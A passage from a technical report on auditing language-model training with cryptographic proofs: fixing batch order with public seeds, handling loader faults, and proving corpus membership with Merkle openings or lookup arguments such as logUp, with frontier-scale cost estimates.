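Drawing randomness from an outside source removes even this much control. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a protocol for zero-knowledge proofs of training, tested on small image classifiers and recommender systems. The trainer publishes a commitment to every data item, and the commitments are sorted so that it can't choose the numbering. It then uses timestamped random bits from a public source to set the reading order. Those bits didn't exist when the trainer committed, so it couldn't try different commitments to get an order it preferred. When no such source is available, ZkAudit uses the Merkle root of the data instead, which is close to the rule of Choi and colleagues. Both groups have to assume that the hash function behaves like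 a truly random function, which no real hash function does exactly.

An outside source of randomness must be trustworthy, and its old values must stay available for years if someone wants to recheck the run. A seed computed from the corpus root is easier to check later. Trainers can get most of the advantages of both by publishing the root, waiting for the next public random value, and hashing the two together to produce the seed.

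A trainer could still abandon a run with an unwelcome batch order and commit again. In Liu and Sharma's system, the verifier registers one attempt for each random session number and treats an aborted run as a failure. A public log would at least make repeated commitments visible.

All of these methods need the data before training on it begins, which isn't a problem for pretraining on a fixed corpus. When data arrives in instalments, Choi and colleagues derive a new seed for each one, which works if the instalment is large enough that nobody can search through its possible orders. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text, receives a score for it and trains on the result, so nobody can hash the data in advance. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply there. The trainer can still record the generated text and add it to the chain once the model has produced it.

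### Why the order belongs in the claim

Published work shows that the choice and order of legitimate examples can influence the trained weights, so proving that every example came from the corpus guarantees less if the trainer can choose the order. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues fix the order partly for this reason. They acknowledge that a fixed order gives no protection if someone has manipulated the documents themselves.

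Most later work on the practicality of such attacks is about a closely related trick called data forging. A trainer uses a forbidden batch and then claims that a batch of permitted examples produced the same update. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving that a model has unlearned data, distinguishes exact forgery, in which the two updates are identical, from approximate forgery, in which they differ slightly. An approximate forgery can pass only if the auditor tolerates small differences.

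Findings so far on whether different batches could produce the same weights are mostly reassuring. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions, quick to check on a saved checkpoint, under which no other set of samples could have produced the weights at that step. The conditions held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. They also argued that auditors should accept no error, because computer arithmetic is deterministic.

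Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that this is realistic only if the auditor has the original hardware and software. They measured how much hardware noise changes the weights in honest reruns of several kinds of network, including transformers, the type used in language models. Existing forging attacks often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor that sets its tolerance at the level of ordinary noise would catch them. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that finding a valid exact forgery may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, and they call for more research on stronger attacks.

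These results help only an auditor that recomputes the update, which a data-loader proof doesn't do. The fixed order helps by preventing a trainer from searching the whole corpus for a convincing substitute for a forbidden batch. The rule determines the 2,048 sequences for that step, so those particular sequences would have to reproduce the update.

### When the loader departs from the order

Even an honest trainer needs to record the batches, because data loaders don't always follow the ordering rule. After most loader faults, every recorded entry is still a leaf of the committed tree, so membership proofs pass and only comparing the record with the expected order reveals the fault.

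Restarts are the most common case. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint at step 41,000 and crashes at step 41,700. The trainer goes back to the checkpoint and repeats 700 steps, so the record contains two sets of entries for those steps, with about 1.4 million in each. If the trainer saved the data loader's position along with the weights, the two sets match. If it didn't, the loader may start again from the top of the permutation, in which case the second record for step 41,001 will list the leaves that belong to step 1.

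After a crash, the trainer should keep the abandoned steps in the chain and add an entry that names the checkpoint it returned to. The auditor can then follow the path that led to the final weights. A rule that rejects aborted runs needs an exception for these restarts. The exception is safe as long as the seed stays the same, because restarting then doesn't give the trainer a new batch order.

A single permutation over the whole corpus keeps the data mixture roughly constant. To vary it, for example by using more code towards the end, the trainer can use one permutation for each source and publish a schedule of each source's share at every step. If someone changes the mixture without updating the schedule, the entries stop matching the rule at that step and usually don't match again. A revised schedule should be public before it takes effect, and the seed should depend on it.

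Loaders usually read the sequences from many files, called shards. If the running example used 10,000 shards, each would hold about 183,000 sequences. A loader that skips an unreadable shard omits its leaves from the record, and one that reads a shard twice lists its leaves twice. Neither fault exposes the model to an excluded document.

Even an honest record of one pass may also be missing a few leaves, because many loaders drop an incomplete last batch. In the running example, 1,831,054,687 complete sequences fill 894,069 batches, with 1,375 left over. The auditor can work out which leaves should be missing, since they are the last 1,375 in the permutation.

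Large runs also divide loading among many processes. Suppose 256 processes each load 8 of the 2,048 sequences in a batch. If a configuration error gives two processes the same number, they load the same 8 sequences, so the batch contains 8 repeats and lacks 8 other sequences. Restarting on a different number of machines changes which process loads which sequences, so to keep the record comparable, entries should follow each sequence's position in the whole batch, regardless of which machine loaded it. Some program then has to collect 256 partial lists at every step, and the auditor cannot distinguish a lost list from one that the trainer withheld. Liu and Sharma tested their records on sharded training, but their main overhead measurements come from two GPUs, so it is unclear how well this works with thousands.

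These faults are harmless in themselves, but an auditor shouldn't simply excuse them. Skipped sequences can hide added data, and a trainer could blame any awkward gap on a broken shard. The auditor should ask the trainer to log each fault in the chain when it happens. An explanation that first appears after the auditor has found the gap is much weaker evidence.

### Public and hidden orders

Publishing the batch order reveals more than publishing the root alone. If the leaves are grouped by source, outsiders can see how much of each group the trainer used and when. Repeated positions show which sequences the trainer chose to repeat. If the leaves are unsalted, anyone who can guess a sequence can learn when the trainer used it.

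In an unreviewed preprint, Akgül and colleagues describe a sampler with two modes. In the public mode, the seed is open and the trainer supplies the Merkle paths for each batch. In the private mode, the trainer keeps the positions secret and proves in zero knowledge that it knows valid paths from the batch entries to the root. With their scheme, a trainer could also prove limits on how many examples each category contributes in a pass, showing that it respected a declared mixture without revealing which examples it drew.

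The private mode gives up the main advantage of a fixed order, because proving that the hidden positions are somewhere in the tree doesn't show how the trainer chose them. To recover that advantage, the trainer must also prove that each hidden position is the output of the permutation under the committed seed. This adds a cipher or hash computation to the proof for each of the 1.83 billion entries.

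If the auditor is willing to sign a confidentiality agreement, the trainer can use a method that takes much less computation. The trainer publishes a salted commitment to the seed and opens it only to the auditor, who can then recompute the whole order. The public sees only the commitment and the chain, so it has to trust the auditor.

A trainer that wants to convince the public without revealing the order has to prove that every entry is a leaf. It can do this with a Merkle opening for each entry or with a lookup argument, a single short proof that covers them all. The trainer also has to prove this if the loader's order is too irregular for the auditor to recompute.

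## Proving that every batch entry is in the corpus: hash-tree openings and lookup arguments

Merkle openings are the simpler way to prove that every batch entry is a leaf, and their security depends only on the hash function. A lookup argument treats the record and the corpus as two long lists and proves with a single calculation that every value in the first also appears in the second. It is more mathematically complex but can require much less work per entry when the lists are long.

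### Opening paths in the clear

In the running example, opening the 2,048 entries of one batch separately takes 31 siblings each, or 63,488 in total (about 2 MB). Some of these are redundant. In the eight-leaf tree, m3 and m4 need three siblings each if the trainer opens them separately, but only N12 and N5678 if the trainer opens them together, because each leaf hash is the other's sibling and their paths are the same from there up.

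A shuffled batch gains less from this because its 2,048 leaves lie at random places in the tree, so most of their paths meet only near the top. Sharing reduces the number of siblings to about 39,000, a saving of 38%. If the leaves were side by side, the whole batch would need only 20 siblings. But the trainer can't arrange the leaves in the order training will read them when building the tree, because that order depends on the finished corpus root.

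If the trainer sends openings in the clear, the auditor also learns which leaves each batch used. To hide this, the trainer can prove the paths in zero knowledge, as Akgül and colleagues do in their private mode.

### Proving a path without revealing it

The trainer first records a commitment to each entry's leaf hash instead of the hash itself, because anyone with the list of leaves could look up a bare hash and find its position. Each commitment uses a new random salt, so two uses of the same leaf look unrelated.

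For each entry, the corpus root and the recorded commitment are public. The leaf hash, the salt, the 31 siblings and the position stay private. The trainer then proves in zero knowledge that it knows private values for which:

- the recorded commitment opens to the leaf hash;
- hashing upwards from the leaf, with each binary digit of the position deciding whether the sibling goes on the left or the right, ends in the corpus root.

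*SoK*, a survey of lookup arguments by Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues, classes hash-tree openings with the older methods for looking up entries in a large table, and names a 2013 system called Pantry as an early example. Preparing the table takes little more than building the tree, but the proof has to cover 31 hash computations for every entry looked up. Even one hash takes a lot of computation to prove, because proof systems work with arithmetic on large numbers, while common hash functions manipulate individual bits.

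### A small system for credit-card records

Sharma's thesis combines hidden membership checks with a proof of training. The models are linear and logistic regressions, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, and the data is the public UCI Default of Credit Card Clients dataset. Batches hold up to 256 records, with up to 23 features each.

The purpose is the reverse of a data-loader proof. A bank suspects that a company has trained on stolen customer records, and wants to know which training records are its own. The check itself would serve a developer with a filtered corpus equally well, except that every record should then turn out to be in the set. It runs as follows:

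1. The bank commits to each of its records, places the commitments in a tree and publishes the root.
2. Before training, the company publishes a commitment to each training record, made in the same way, and a commitment to each column of the data.
3. For each training step, the company proves the gradient arithmetic against the column commitments.
4. The bank proves, for each training record, whether its commitment is in the tree, and the auditor checks all the proofs.

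The tree always has 128 levels because a record's position depends on its commitment, not on a running number. A membership proof contains about five 32-byte values per level, or about 20 KB in total. Every node holds a salted commitment, which keeps the rest of the set hidden.

Sharma reports that the proof for one gradient step takes the company about 3 seconds to produce and the auditor half a second to check, and is about 80 KB at the largest settings. In the full audits, which mixed the bank's records with others in varying proportions, the system identified every record from the bank and wrongly flagged none. Membership proofs for 256 records total about 5 MB, roughly 64 times the size of the gradient proof for the same batch, but the auditor needs to check each record only once, however often the company trains on it.

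The method for hiding the batch would be impractical for a language model. A column of zeros and ones marks which records are in the batch, and the gradient formula multiplies every record by its mark. Each step therefore sums over the whole dataset, so proving time grows with the size of the dataset instead of the batch. In the running example, each of the 894,000 steps would have to process 1.83 billion sequences.

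The record commitments are also unsalted, because the bank and the company must compute the same value independently. Outsiders can therefore test guesses against them, as they can with unsalted leaves.

The gap noted earlier between the record commitments and the column commitments is a more serious weakness, because a dishonest company could pass the membership check with one set of records and train on another. Hafezi and colleagues explain that lookup arguments usually avoid such a gap by sharing a single commitment with the other proof.

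### Comparing two lists with one sum

Designers of proof systems adopted lookup arguments mainly to avoid awkward computations. For example, a prover can show that a number has at most 16 bits by showing that it appears in a table of all 16-bit numbers. According to Hafezi and colleagues, using lookup arguments to check membership in a large set, such as a text corpus, is less explored.

The method known as logUp comes from Haböck (2022), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*. Write f₁, …, fₙ for the entries of the batch record and t₁, …, t_N for the leaves of the corpus, and treat them as plain numbers for now. Let mⱼ be the multiplicity of leaf tⱼ, the number of times it occurs in the record. The trainer proves that, at a random point α,

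*Σᵢ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ).*

If every entry is in the table, the two sides contain the same fractions, grouped differently. If the record instead contains a value z that is not in the table, the term 1/(α − z) on the left grows without limit as α approaches z, and no term on the right does. The two sides are therefore different functions of α and can agree at only a few points. The actual calculation takes place in a finite field, where nothing grows without limit, so Haböck's proof uses algebra to make this argument exact.

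The simplest finite field is arithmetic modulo a prime p, where division means multiplying by an inverse. Take p = 101, the table {3, 5, 8, 9}, the batch (5, 9, 5) and α = 20. The inverse of 20 − 5 = 15 is 27, since 15 × 27 = 405 = 4 × 101 + 1. The inverse of 20 − 9 = 11 is 46. The left side is

27 + 46 + 27 = 100.

The multiplicities are 0, 2, 0 and 1, so the right side is 2 × 27 + 46 = 100, and the check passes.

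If 6, which is not in the table, replaces the 9, the inverse of 20 − 6 = 14 is 65, and the left side becomes 27 + 65 + 27 = 119, which is 18 modulo 101. With a multiplicity of 2 on entry 5, the right side is 54, so the check fails.

But a trainer that already knows α can make the check pass. It needs a multiplicity m on entry 5 with 27m = 18 modulo 101, so m = 68, since 68 × 27 = 1,836 = 18 × 101 + 18. The trainer must therefore commit to the batch record, the table and the multiplicities before anyone chooses α. If it commits to m = 68 first, the two sides agree only at α = 20. An auditor who picks α at random, avoiding the four table entries, has a 1 in 97 chance of picking that value.

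Usually no auditor is present to choose α, so the trainer computes it by hashing everything it has committed to so far. The trainer can't control the result, provided the hash covers all the commitments. If the hash omitted the commitment to the multiplicities, a trainer could compute α, solve for m as above, and produce a false proof that verifies.

A real proof needs a field with far more than 101 elements. Haböck bounds the chance of a false pass by roughly the combined length of the two lists divided by the size of the field. Many fast proof systems use a prime of about 31 bits, which is far too small for lists of 1.83 billion entries, so they draw α from an extension field, whose elements are short lists of ordinary field elements with their own rule for multiplication. With four elements from a 31-bit prime field, the extension field has about 2^124 elements, and the bound for the running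 example is about one in 2^92.

### Proving the sum

The trainer must prove that the two sums are equal without the auditor adding up billions of fractions. It commits to each list as a polynomial, in a form that lets it later prove the polynomial's value at any single point. In Haböck's protocol, it also commits to a column of helper values h, where each hᵢ should equal the fraction 1/(α − fᵢ). It then proves that hᵢ × (α − fᵢ) = 1 for every i, which confirms the helpers without division, and that the helpers add up to the claimed total.

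Both proofs use the sumcheck protocol, a standard way to prove the sum of a long list. The prover and verifier halve the list in each round, so 2^31 values take 31 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only the value of each committed polynomial at one random point.

Papini and Haböck (2023), in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR*, reduce what the trainer has to commit to. Their version adds the fractions in pairs up a tree, as schoolchildren do, by keeping the top and the bottom separate:

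a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd).

For the batch (5, 9, 5), the first pair is 1/15 + 1/11 = 26/165, which is 26/64 modulo 101. Adding 1/15 gives (26 × 15 + 64)/(64 × 15), which reduces to 50/51 modulo 101. The inverse of 51 is 2, so the total is 100, as before. The prover never needs the individual inverses, so it commits only to the lists and the multiplicities, with no helper columns. A layered proof method called GKR, after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, then checks the tree of additions from the top down.

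### When the field is too small

The logUp equation can fail to detect a foreign value that occurs often enough. In the example, each 6 in the batch adds 65 to the left side. With 101 copies, the total added is 101 × 65, which is zero modulo 101, so the check would pass.

The number of copies that cancel is the characteristic of the field, which is the prime for arithmetic modulo a prime. Haböck therefore requires the characteristic to exceed the number of lookups. *LogUp*, a documentation page for the Miden virtual machine, which uses the method, gives a similar limit. An extension field doesn't help, because it has the same characteristic as its base field.

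BabyBear, a field popular in fast proof systems, has characteristic 2,013,265,921. The running example has about 1.83 billion entries, so it fits with about 9% to spare. Training on 10% more data, or going over the corpus twice, would exceed the limit. Sumcheck works on lists whose length is a power of two, but padding the record to 2^31 entries would also exceed the limit, with 2,147,483,648 lookups. The trainer can instead arrange the record in 14 columns of 2^27 entries, about 1.88 billion in all.

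A trainer could hardly exploit the gap in this setting, because hiding one excluded sequence would require entering it in the record two billion times, and a model trained that way would be useless. But once the limit is exceeded, the theorem no longer applies, and the auditor would have to accept an argument specific to this setting instead of a general one.

Eagen and Haböck (2024), in *Bypassing the characteristic bound in logUp*, remove the limit by giving each lookup its own random weight. After the trainer has committed to the record, the auditor sends a random number γ, and the i-th fraction gets γ^i as its numerator instead of 1. The multiplicity of a leaf becomes the sum of the weights of its occurrences. Copies of a foreign value now cancel only if γ is a root of a particular polynomial, rather than whenever the number of copies is a multiple of p. This adds an error of at most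 the number of lookups divided by the size of the extension field, so the total error stays negligible.

The weighted multiplicities are no longer counts, which matters when the trainer wants to prove how often it used each leaf. Eagen and Haböck also describe a simpler variant for when the number of lookups moderately exceeds p. It splits the lookups into groups smaller than p and gives each group one fixed weight. With a degree-four extension of BabyBear, this covers about 8 billion lookups, which would be enough for four passes over the corpus in the running example. The four components of each multiplicity are still ordinary counts, one per group.

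### From numbers to training sequences

The entries of a real batch record are hashes or whole sequences, not single numbers. A 256-bit hash takes about eight BabyBear elements, so the corpus becomes a table with eight columns, and the trainer has to look up complete rows.

Looking up each column separately would let a trainer build a sequence that isn't in the corpus out of parts of permitted ones. For example, suppose the table has the rows (3, 7) and (5, 2). The batch entry (5, 7) isn't a row of the table, but it would pass both lookups because 5 occurs in the first column and 7 in the second.

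The fix is to compress each row into one number with a random multiplier δ. The row (c₁, c₂, c₃, …) becomes c₁ + δc₂ + δ²c₃ + …, and the ordinary lookup runs on the results. With δ = 10, the two table rows become 73 and 25, and the false entry becomes 75, which matches neither. The trainer must commit to both lists before learning δ, for the same reason as with α. Haböck's paper gives a version that uses several random multipliers instead of powers of δ, and shows that the error bound for α is unchanged.

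The same trick could work on the tokens themselves, but each row would then have 8,192 columns, and the trainer would have to commit to all 15 trillion tokens of the corpus in the form the proof system needs. A data-loader proof can avoid this by looking up leaf hashes, because the corpus root already ties each hash to its tokens. Looking up whole rows of tokens becomes useful when another proof needs the tokens as input.

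Lookups into tables of rows are also called vector lookups or segment lookups. Hafezi and colleagues list SublonK among the proof systems that build them by extending the logUp equation. They also describe a method whose checking time doesn't grow with row length. It turns the table into a list of triples, each holding a value, its position in the row and the row number. For a training sequence, the trainer would look up 8,192 triples and prove that they all have the same row number and that their positions run in order. Without this proof, it could again assemble a sequence from pieces. The running example would require 15 trillion lookups, about 7,450 times the BabyBear limit, so the trainer would need a larger field or the weights of Eagen and Haböck.

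Rows also let the trainer prove the order of batch entries. If each row of the table holds a leaf's position next to its hash, the trainer can look up the pair to show that the entry is the leaf at a stated position. Hafezi and colleagues call this an indexed lookup. An indexed lookup and a proof that the position follows from the committed seed together give a private version of the ordering rule.

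### Connecting the lookup to the published roots

A lookup argument compares two committed columns. On its own, it doesn't show that the table column holds the leaves under the corpus root, or that the other column holds the entries under the published batch roots. A trainer that could choose the columns freely could produce valid proofs about data that nobody used, as the company in Sharma's scheme could.

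If the leaves are salted, the trainer can publish the leaf hashes and the batch record. The auditor then computes the roots and the two column commitments from the same lists. Publishing these lists reveals nothing about the text, but it shows when the trainer used each leaf.

A trainer that keeps the lists private has to prove the link. It computes the corpus tree once inside the proof, from the table column up to the corpus root, and does the same for the trees over the batches. A tree has about as many internal nodes as leaves, so for a single pass over the corpus, computing all the trees takes about two hashes per entry, compared with 31 for an opening. Salting each entry afresh adds about one more. Most of the saving over separate openings comes from computing the trees only once, since the lookup itself needs no hashing beyond that of the polynomial commitments.

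Most lookup arguments assume the table is public, and researchers usually present them without zero knowledge, leaving it as an extension. Hafezi and colleagues cite the original versions of cq and Lasso as examples. A developer that wants to hide its corpus needs a variant that hides both the table and the entries, unless salted leaf hashes provide enough privacy.

### How other lookup arguments compare

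Before logUp, most systems used Plookup or a variant of it. Plookup merges the batch into the table and sorts the result. For the batch (5, 9, 5) and the table (3, 5, 8, 9), the merged list is 3, 5, 5, 5, 8, 9, 9. Each adjacent pair in it is either two equal values or a step between adjacent table entries. If the batch also contained a 6, the merged list would step from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 8, and the table has neither step. The prover shows that the adjacent pairs are exactly the table's steps plus one equal pair for each batch entry.

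Plookup has to commit to the merged list, which is as long as the table and all the lookups together. LogUp replaces that list with a single column of multiplicities. By Haböck's operation counts, logUp is about 1.5 times as fast as Plookup when one column of lookups goes to a table of the same length, and 3.9 to 4.5 times as fast with 20 columns. These are estimates for one kind of commitment, not measured speeds. The running example makes one pass over the corpus and so resembles the single-column case. The choice between Plookup and logUp therefore matters less there than in a system that looks up many columns in one small table.

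Both methods go through the whole table for every proof, which several later schemes avoid. Caulk and cq (short for "cached quotients") process the table once in advance, computing something like a membership proof for every row, and then use only the rows that a proof needs. *flookup* (Gabizon and Khovratovich, 2022) takes a similar approach, with proving time that is independent of the table size. Lasso and Shout take advantage of tables with a regular structure, such as all the results of a simple operation, so the prover never has to write them out in full.

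The table below gives the complexities as Hafezi and colleagues list them, without constant factors. N is the size of the lookup table and n is the number of lookups.

| Scheme | Preparing the table | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plookup | none | (N + n) log(N + n) | constant |
| logUp | none | N log N | constant |
| logUp with GKR | none | N + n | log(N + n) |
| Caulk | N log N | n² + n log N | constant |
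| cq | N log N | n log n | constant |
| Lasso | none | N + n, or proportional to n for structured tables | log² n |
| Shout | none | proportional to n, structured tables only | d log n |

In the last row, d is the number of pieces into which Shout splits each position in the lookup table. Schemes with no preparation still need a commitment to the lookup table.

Caulk and cq depend on KZG, a commitment scheme that needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number and then destroys the number. Anyone who keeps the number can forge proofs. Developers usually split the setup among many participants, so that the secret is safe if at least one of them is honest. Sharma's scheme also uses KZG, and its prototype derives the parameters from fixed strings, which is fine for measuring speed but not for real use. Plookup and logUp also work with commitments built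 from hash functions, which need no secret but make the proofs larger. Stwo and SP1, two current systems for proving program execution, use logUp with hash-based commitments.

Lasso and Shout lose their main advantage on a text corpus, because a corpus has no structure that would let the prover avoid processing the whole table. Lasso still works, but the computation it requires grows with the size of the table.

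Caulk and cq can handle unstructured tables, but each table must be prepared first. Hafezi and colleagues estimate that preparing a table of 2^32 rows takes about 2^37 elliptic-curve operations, or days on a high-performance server. The corpus in the running example fits in a table half that size. A few days of preparation is not prohibitive for a run that takes months. But any change to the table invalidates the preparation, so a developer that adds data during training would have to repeat it for each new root or use one of the newer schemes for tables that change.

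### One step or the whole run

For a proof about a single step, it matters a great deal that the prover's work doesn't depend on the table size. The batch has 2,048 entries and the table has 1.83 billion rows, so nearly all of a logUp prover's work would go to rows that the batch doesn't use. With cq, the work grows as n log n in the batch size n, which is about 22,500 here. An auditor checking one randomly chosen step would therefore do better to use cq, or simply 2,048 Merkle openings.

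The advantage of skipping unused rows disappears when one proof covers the whole run. Training uses each sequence once, so n is nearly equal to N and every row of the table is in use. cq's preprocessing alone then grows faster than the total computation for logUp with GKR.

If the trainer runs only one logUp proof, at the end, the auditor has to wait for it until training is over, because the random α must be chosen after the trainer has committed to every entry and every multiplicity. The trainer could issue a proof each month instead, but each one would have to process the entire table again. The work within a single proof divides well between machines. Once α is fixed, each machine can add up the fractions for its part of the record and prove that partial sum, and the trainer only has to combine the totals.

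For a single pass the trainer can drop the multiplicities altogether, because they should all be 1. The claim then becomes that the record is a rearrangement of the table, and proving it is called a permutation check:

*Σᵢ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σⱼ 1/(α − tⱼ).*

With the table {3, 5, 8, 9} and α = 20, the right side is 6 + 27 + 59 + 46 = 138, or 37 modulo 101. Any record that contains each of the four values once also gives 37. The record (9, 3, 6, 5), with 6 in place of 8, gives 43. The older form of the check multiplies the terms (α − fᵢ) instead of adding their inverses. It has no limit related to the characteristic, because in any field the product determines which values occur and how many times each occurs, so it would help with a run that is too long for BabyBear.

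The permutation check proves membership and also shows that the trainer used every leaf, so a dishonest trainer can't drop sequences from the record to make room for others. But it fails when the trainer harmlessly skips or repeats a leaf, which a lookup would accept. In the running example, the trainer must commit to a separate list of the 1,375 unused sequences left over at the end and add it to the record for the check. Steps that the trainer abandoned after a crash would count as second uses, so they need their own lookup. If a faulty shard caused the loader to skip or repeat thousands of sequences, it is easier to return to multiplicities.

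### Limiting how often a sequence is used

Committed multiplicities let the trainer prove a limit on repetition without revealing the individual counts. To show that it used no leaf more than k times, it proves that every mⱼ is one of 0, 1, …, k. For small k, it can prove that

mⱼ(mⱼ − 1)(mⱼ − 2)…(mⱼ − k) = 0

for every j, since the product is zero only when one of the factors is. For larger k, it can look up the multiplicities in a second table that holds the numbers from 0 to k. In the first example the multiplicities were 0, 2, 0 and 1. With k = 1, the second gives 2 × 1 = 2, so the claim that the trainer used each leaf at most once fails.

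The same method can prove lower limits on multiplicities. In Haböck's protocol, a prover can show that every multiplicity is nonzero by providing the inverse of each, which proves that the record covers the entire table. Haböck writes that he knows of no application for this, but a trainer that repeats some data could use it to prove that it skipped none. O'Brien and colleagues, whose runs went slightly beyond one pass over the data, could prove that every multiplicity is 1 or 2.

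These limits hold only if the multiplicities are true counts. A leaf that occurs p + 1 times in the record has a multiplicity of 1 in the field, so the characteristic condition applies here too. The rows of the table must also be distinct. If the value 5 occurred in two rows, a trainer could split four uses between them and stay within a limit of two. Sorting the table makes duplicates easy to rule out, because the trainer then has to prove only that each row is larger than the one before.

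Position numbers in the leaves make every row distinct, even when the text is the same. If each leaf can be used only once, a passage that occurs at fifty leaves can still reach the model fifty times. To limit repetition of the text itself, the trainer has to leave out the position numbers and salts when checking for repeats, or remove duplicate sequences before building the tree. Neither method catches repeated passages that begin at different places in different sequences.

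## What the membership proof costs for a frontier-size run

No one seems to have published measurements of a membership proof for anything close to 1.83 billion training sequences. The totals here come from multiplying the counts in the running example by published unit costs and speeds, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

The computing time depends mostly on what the trainer wants to hide and on whether the proof has to cover the tokens as well as their hashes. If the trainer publishes the leaf hashes, the auditor needs about an hour on one processor core. Hiding the order takes between a few hours and several weeks on one machine. Hashing every token inside a proof takes about a month on a desktop processor.

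### Publishing the hashes

The method that uses the fewest resources needs no proof system. The trainer gives the auditor the salted leaf hashes in tree order (59 GB) and the batch record as a list of leaf positions (7 GB). The download takes about nine minutes at one gigabit per second.

The auditor computes the corpus root from the leaves, which takes about 1.83 billion hashes, and compares it with the published root. It then rebuilds the batch trees from the leaves at the recorded positions, which takes about as many hashes again, and compares the batch roots with those in the chain. At a million hashes a second, a modest speed for one core, both steps together take about an hour. The auditor must hold all 59 GB of leaves in memory, because consecutive entries in the record point to leaves all over the tree.

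The trainer has to hash the whole corpus, about 60 TB, to make the leaves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a network card whose 16 processor cores compute SHA-256, a standard hash function, at about 10 GB per second. That card alone would hash the corpus in about 100 minutes. Reading the corpus from storage could well take longer.

The lists reveal no text, and the salts hide which leaves have identical text, but outsiders can see when the trainer used each sequence and which ones it repeated. The trainer would need another 59 GB to store random 32-byte salts, but it can derive them all from one secret key.

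### Hiding the order

A trainer that wants to keep the order secret has to prove membership in zero knowledge. Proof systems turn a computation into equations called constraints, and the prover's work grows roughly in proportion to their number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put a 30-level Merkle path at about 1,500 constraints, assuming the hash function is Poseidon, which is built from finite-field arithmetic to make it easy to prove.

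With one path for each of the 1.83 billion entries, the total is about 2.7 trillion constraints. It may be about 4.3 trillion, because the same paper gives about 75 constraints for a single hash and each path has 31 levels. The paper assumes, without measuring it, that one GPU can prove about a million constraints per second. At that speed, the paths take 32 to 49 GPU-days, or about $1,500 to $2,400 at the paper's price of $2 per GPU-hour.

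That speed is for a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can prove the execution of any program. Software that proves only hashes appears to be much faster. *Benchmark Hash in SNARK*, an undated set of tests, ran several such provers on four threads of a desktop processor. Plonky3, an open-source toolkit for building proof systems, proved about a million calls to Poseidon2, Poseidon's successor, in 1.34 seconds, or about 780,000 calls per second.

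Each call combines two child hashes into a parent, so a path takes 31 calls. Opening the salted commitment in the batch record takes one more call per entry, and so does building the batch tree. At 33 calls per entry, the run needs about 60 billion, which would take 21 hours at the measured speed. A real system would be slower because it also has to prove which child goes on the left and that each hash feeds into the next.

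A lookup argument or a permutation check needs only about three calls per entry, or 5.5 billion calls in total. These take about two hours, plus the time for the lookup itself.

For the lookup, memory is a bigger problem than arithmetic. After the trainer compresses each row to one 16-byte extension-field element, each of the two lists takes 29 GB, and the tree of partial sums above it takes about twice that. The trainer therefore has to split the job across several GPUs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports a similar limit in its measurements of six provers for AI workloads. One fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit in the memory of a 40 GB card, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB card. The paper also reports that GPU lookups lose time to synchronisation during the inversions in the logUp sum. The GKR version needs no individual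 inversions, so it may avoid this problem.

The proofs also need compressing. In the benchmark, a proof of a million calls was 2.87 MB. At that rate, 60 billion calls would need about 165 GB of proofs, nearly three times the size of the list of hashes that the trainer is trying not to publish. The lookup version would need about 15 GB. The usual remedy is recursion, in which the trainer proves that it has checked the smaller proofs and sends only the final one, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to be about 200 KB. Checking one 2.87 MB proof means hashing most of its contents, which takes roughly 90,000 calls, so the first round of recursion adds about a tenth to the hashing.

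The proof for a single training step is small and takes little compute. The paths for 2,048 entries take 63,488 calls, and in the benchmark 65,536 calls took 79 milliseconds. The proof was 2.3 MB, slightly larger than the 2 MB of plain openings it would replace, so the trainer would gain privacy but save no space.

These speeds are slightly optimistic, according to the benchmark, because the field was too small to prove the full 128-bit security level. They also look better than they should because the tests report no overhead for masking private values, which a zero-knowledge proof requires.

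### Hashing the tokens inside the proof

So far the proof has covered only hashes. To show that each leaf hash belongs to a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the trainer has to hash the tokens inside the proof. A Poseidon2 call can take in eight tokens, so a sequence needs 1,024 calls and the whole corpus needs about 1.9 trillion. That is about 30 times as many calls as all the Merkle paths need, and about 340 times as many as the lookup version needs.

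At a million calls per second, this takes 22 days. The measured speeds fall on both sides of that:

| Prover and machine | Poseidon2 calls per second | Time for the whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Stwo, four desktop threads | 430,000 | 51 days |
| Plonky3, four desktop threads | 780,000 | 28 days |
| Plonky3, M3 Max laptop chip | over 2 million | under 11 days |

The first two rows come from the same independent benchmark, and the last is a December 2024 claim by Polygon (2024), which develops Plonky3. In each case the work divides almost perfectly between machines, so thirty desktops could finish in a day or two. At the 75 constraints per hash and million constraints per second that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, the proof would take about 1,600 GPU-days, or $78,000, which is still small next to the cost of a frontier training run.

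The choice of hash function matters far more than the choice of prover. BLAKE3, a fast conventional hash, takes 16 four-byte tokens per call, so the corpus needs half as many calls. But Plonky3 proved only 11,000 to 17,000 BLAKE3 calls per second in the same benchmark, and at that rate the proof would take 1.7 to 2.8 years. The largest BLAKE3 test ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB.

A trainer therefore has to decide before building the corpus tree whether it might want a token proof, because changing the hash function changes the corpus root. Poseidon2 is slower than conventional hashes outside a proof. *Poseidon2 in MLIR* reports that Plonky3 took 6.12 milliseconds to compute 10,000 hashes on a desktop processor. At that speed, hashing the corpus takes about 13 days, though this job is also easy to divide. A trainer could also hash the tokens with SHA-256 and use Poseidon2 only for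 the tree above them. The hidden-order proof would then require no more computation than before, but a token proof would be impractical.

Poseidon2 is still a sensible benchmark, though better hash functions may come along. *BenX* (2026) proposes a new function with two variants and compares them with Poseidon2 in Plonky3. Poseidon2 was faster to prove and to verify than both variants, in every field and at every size tested.

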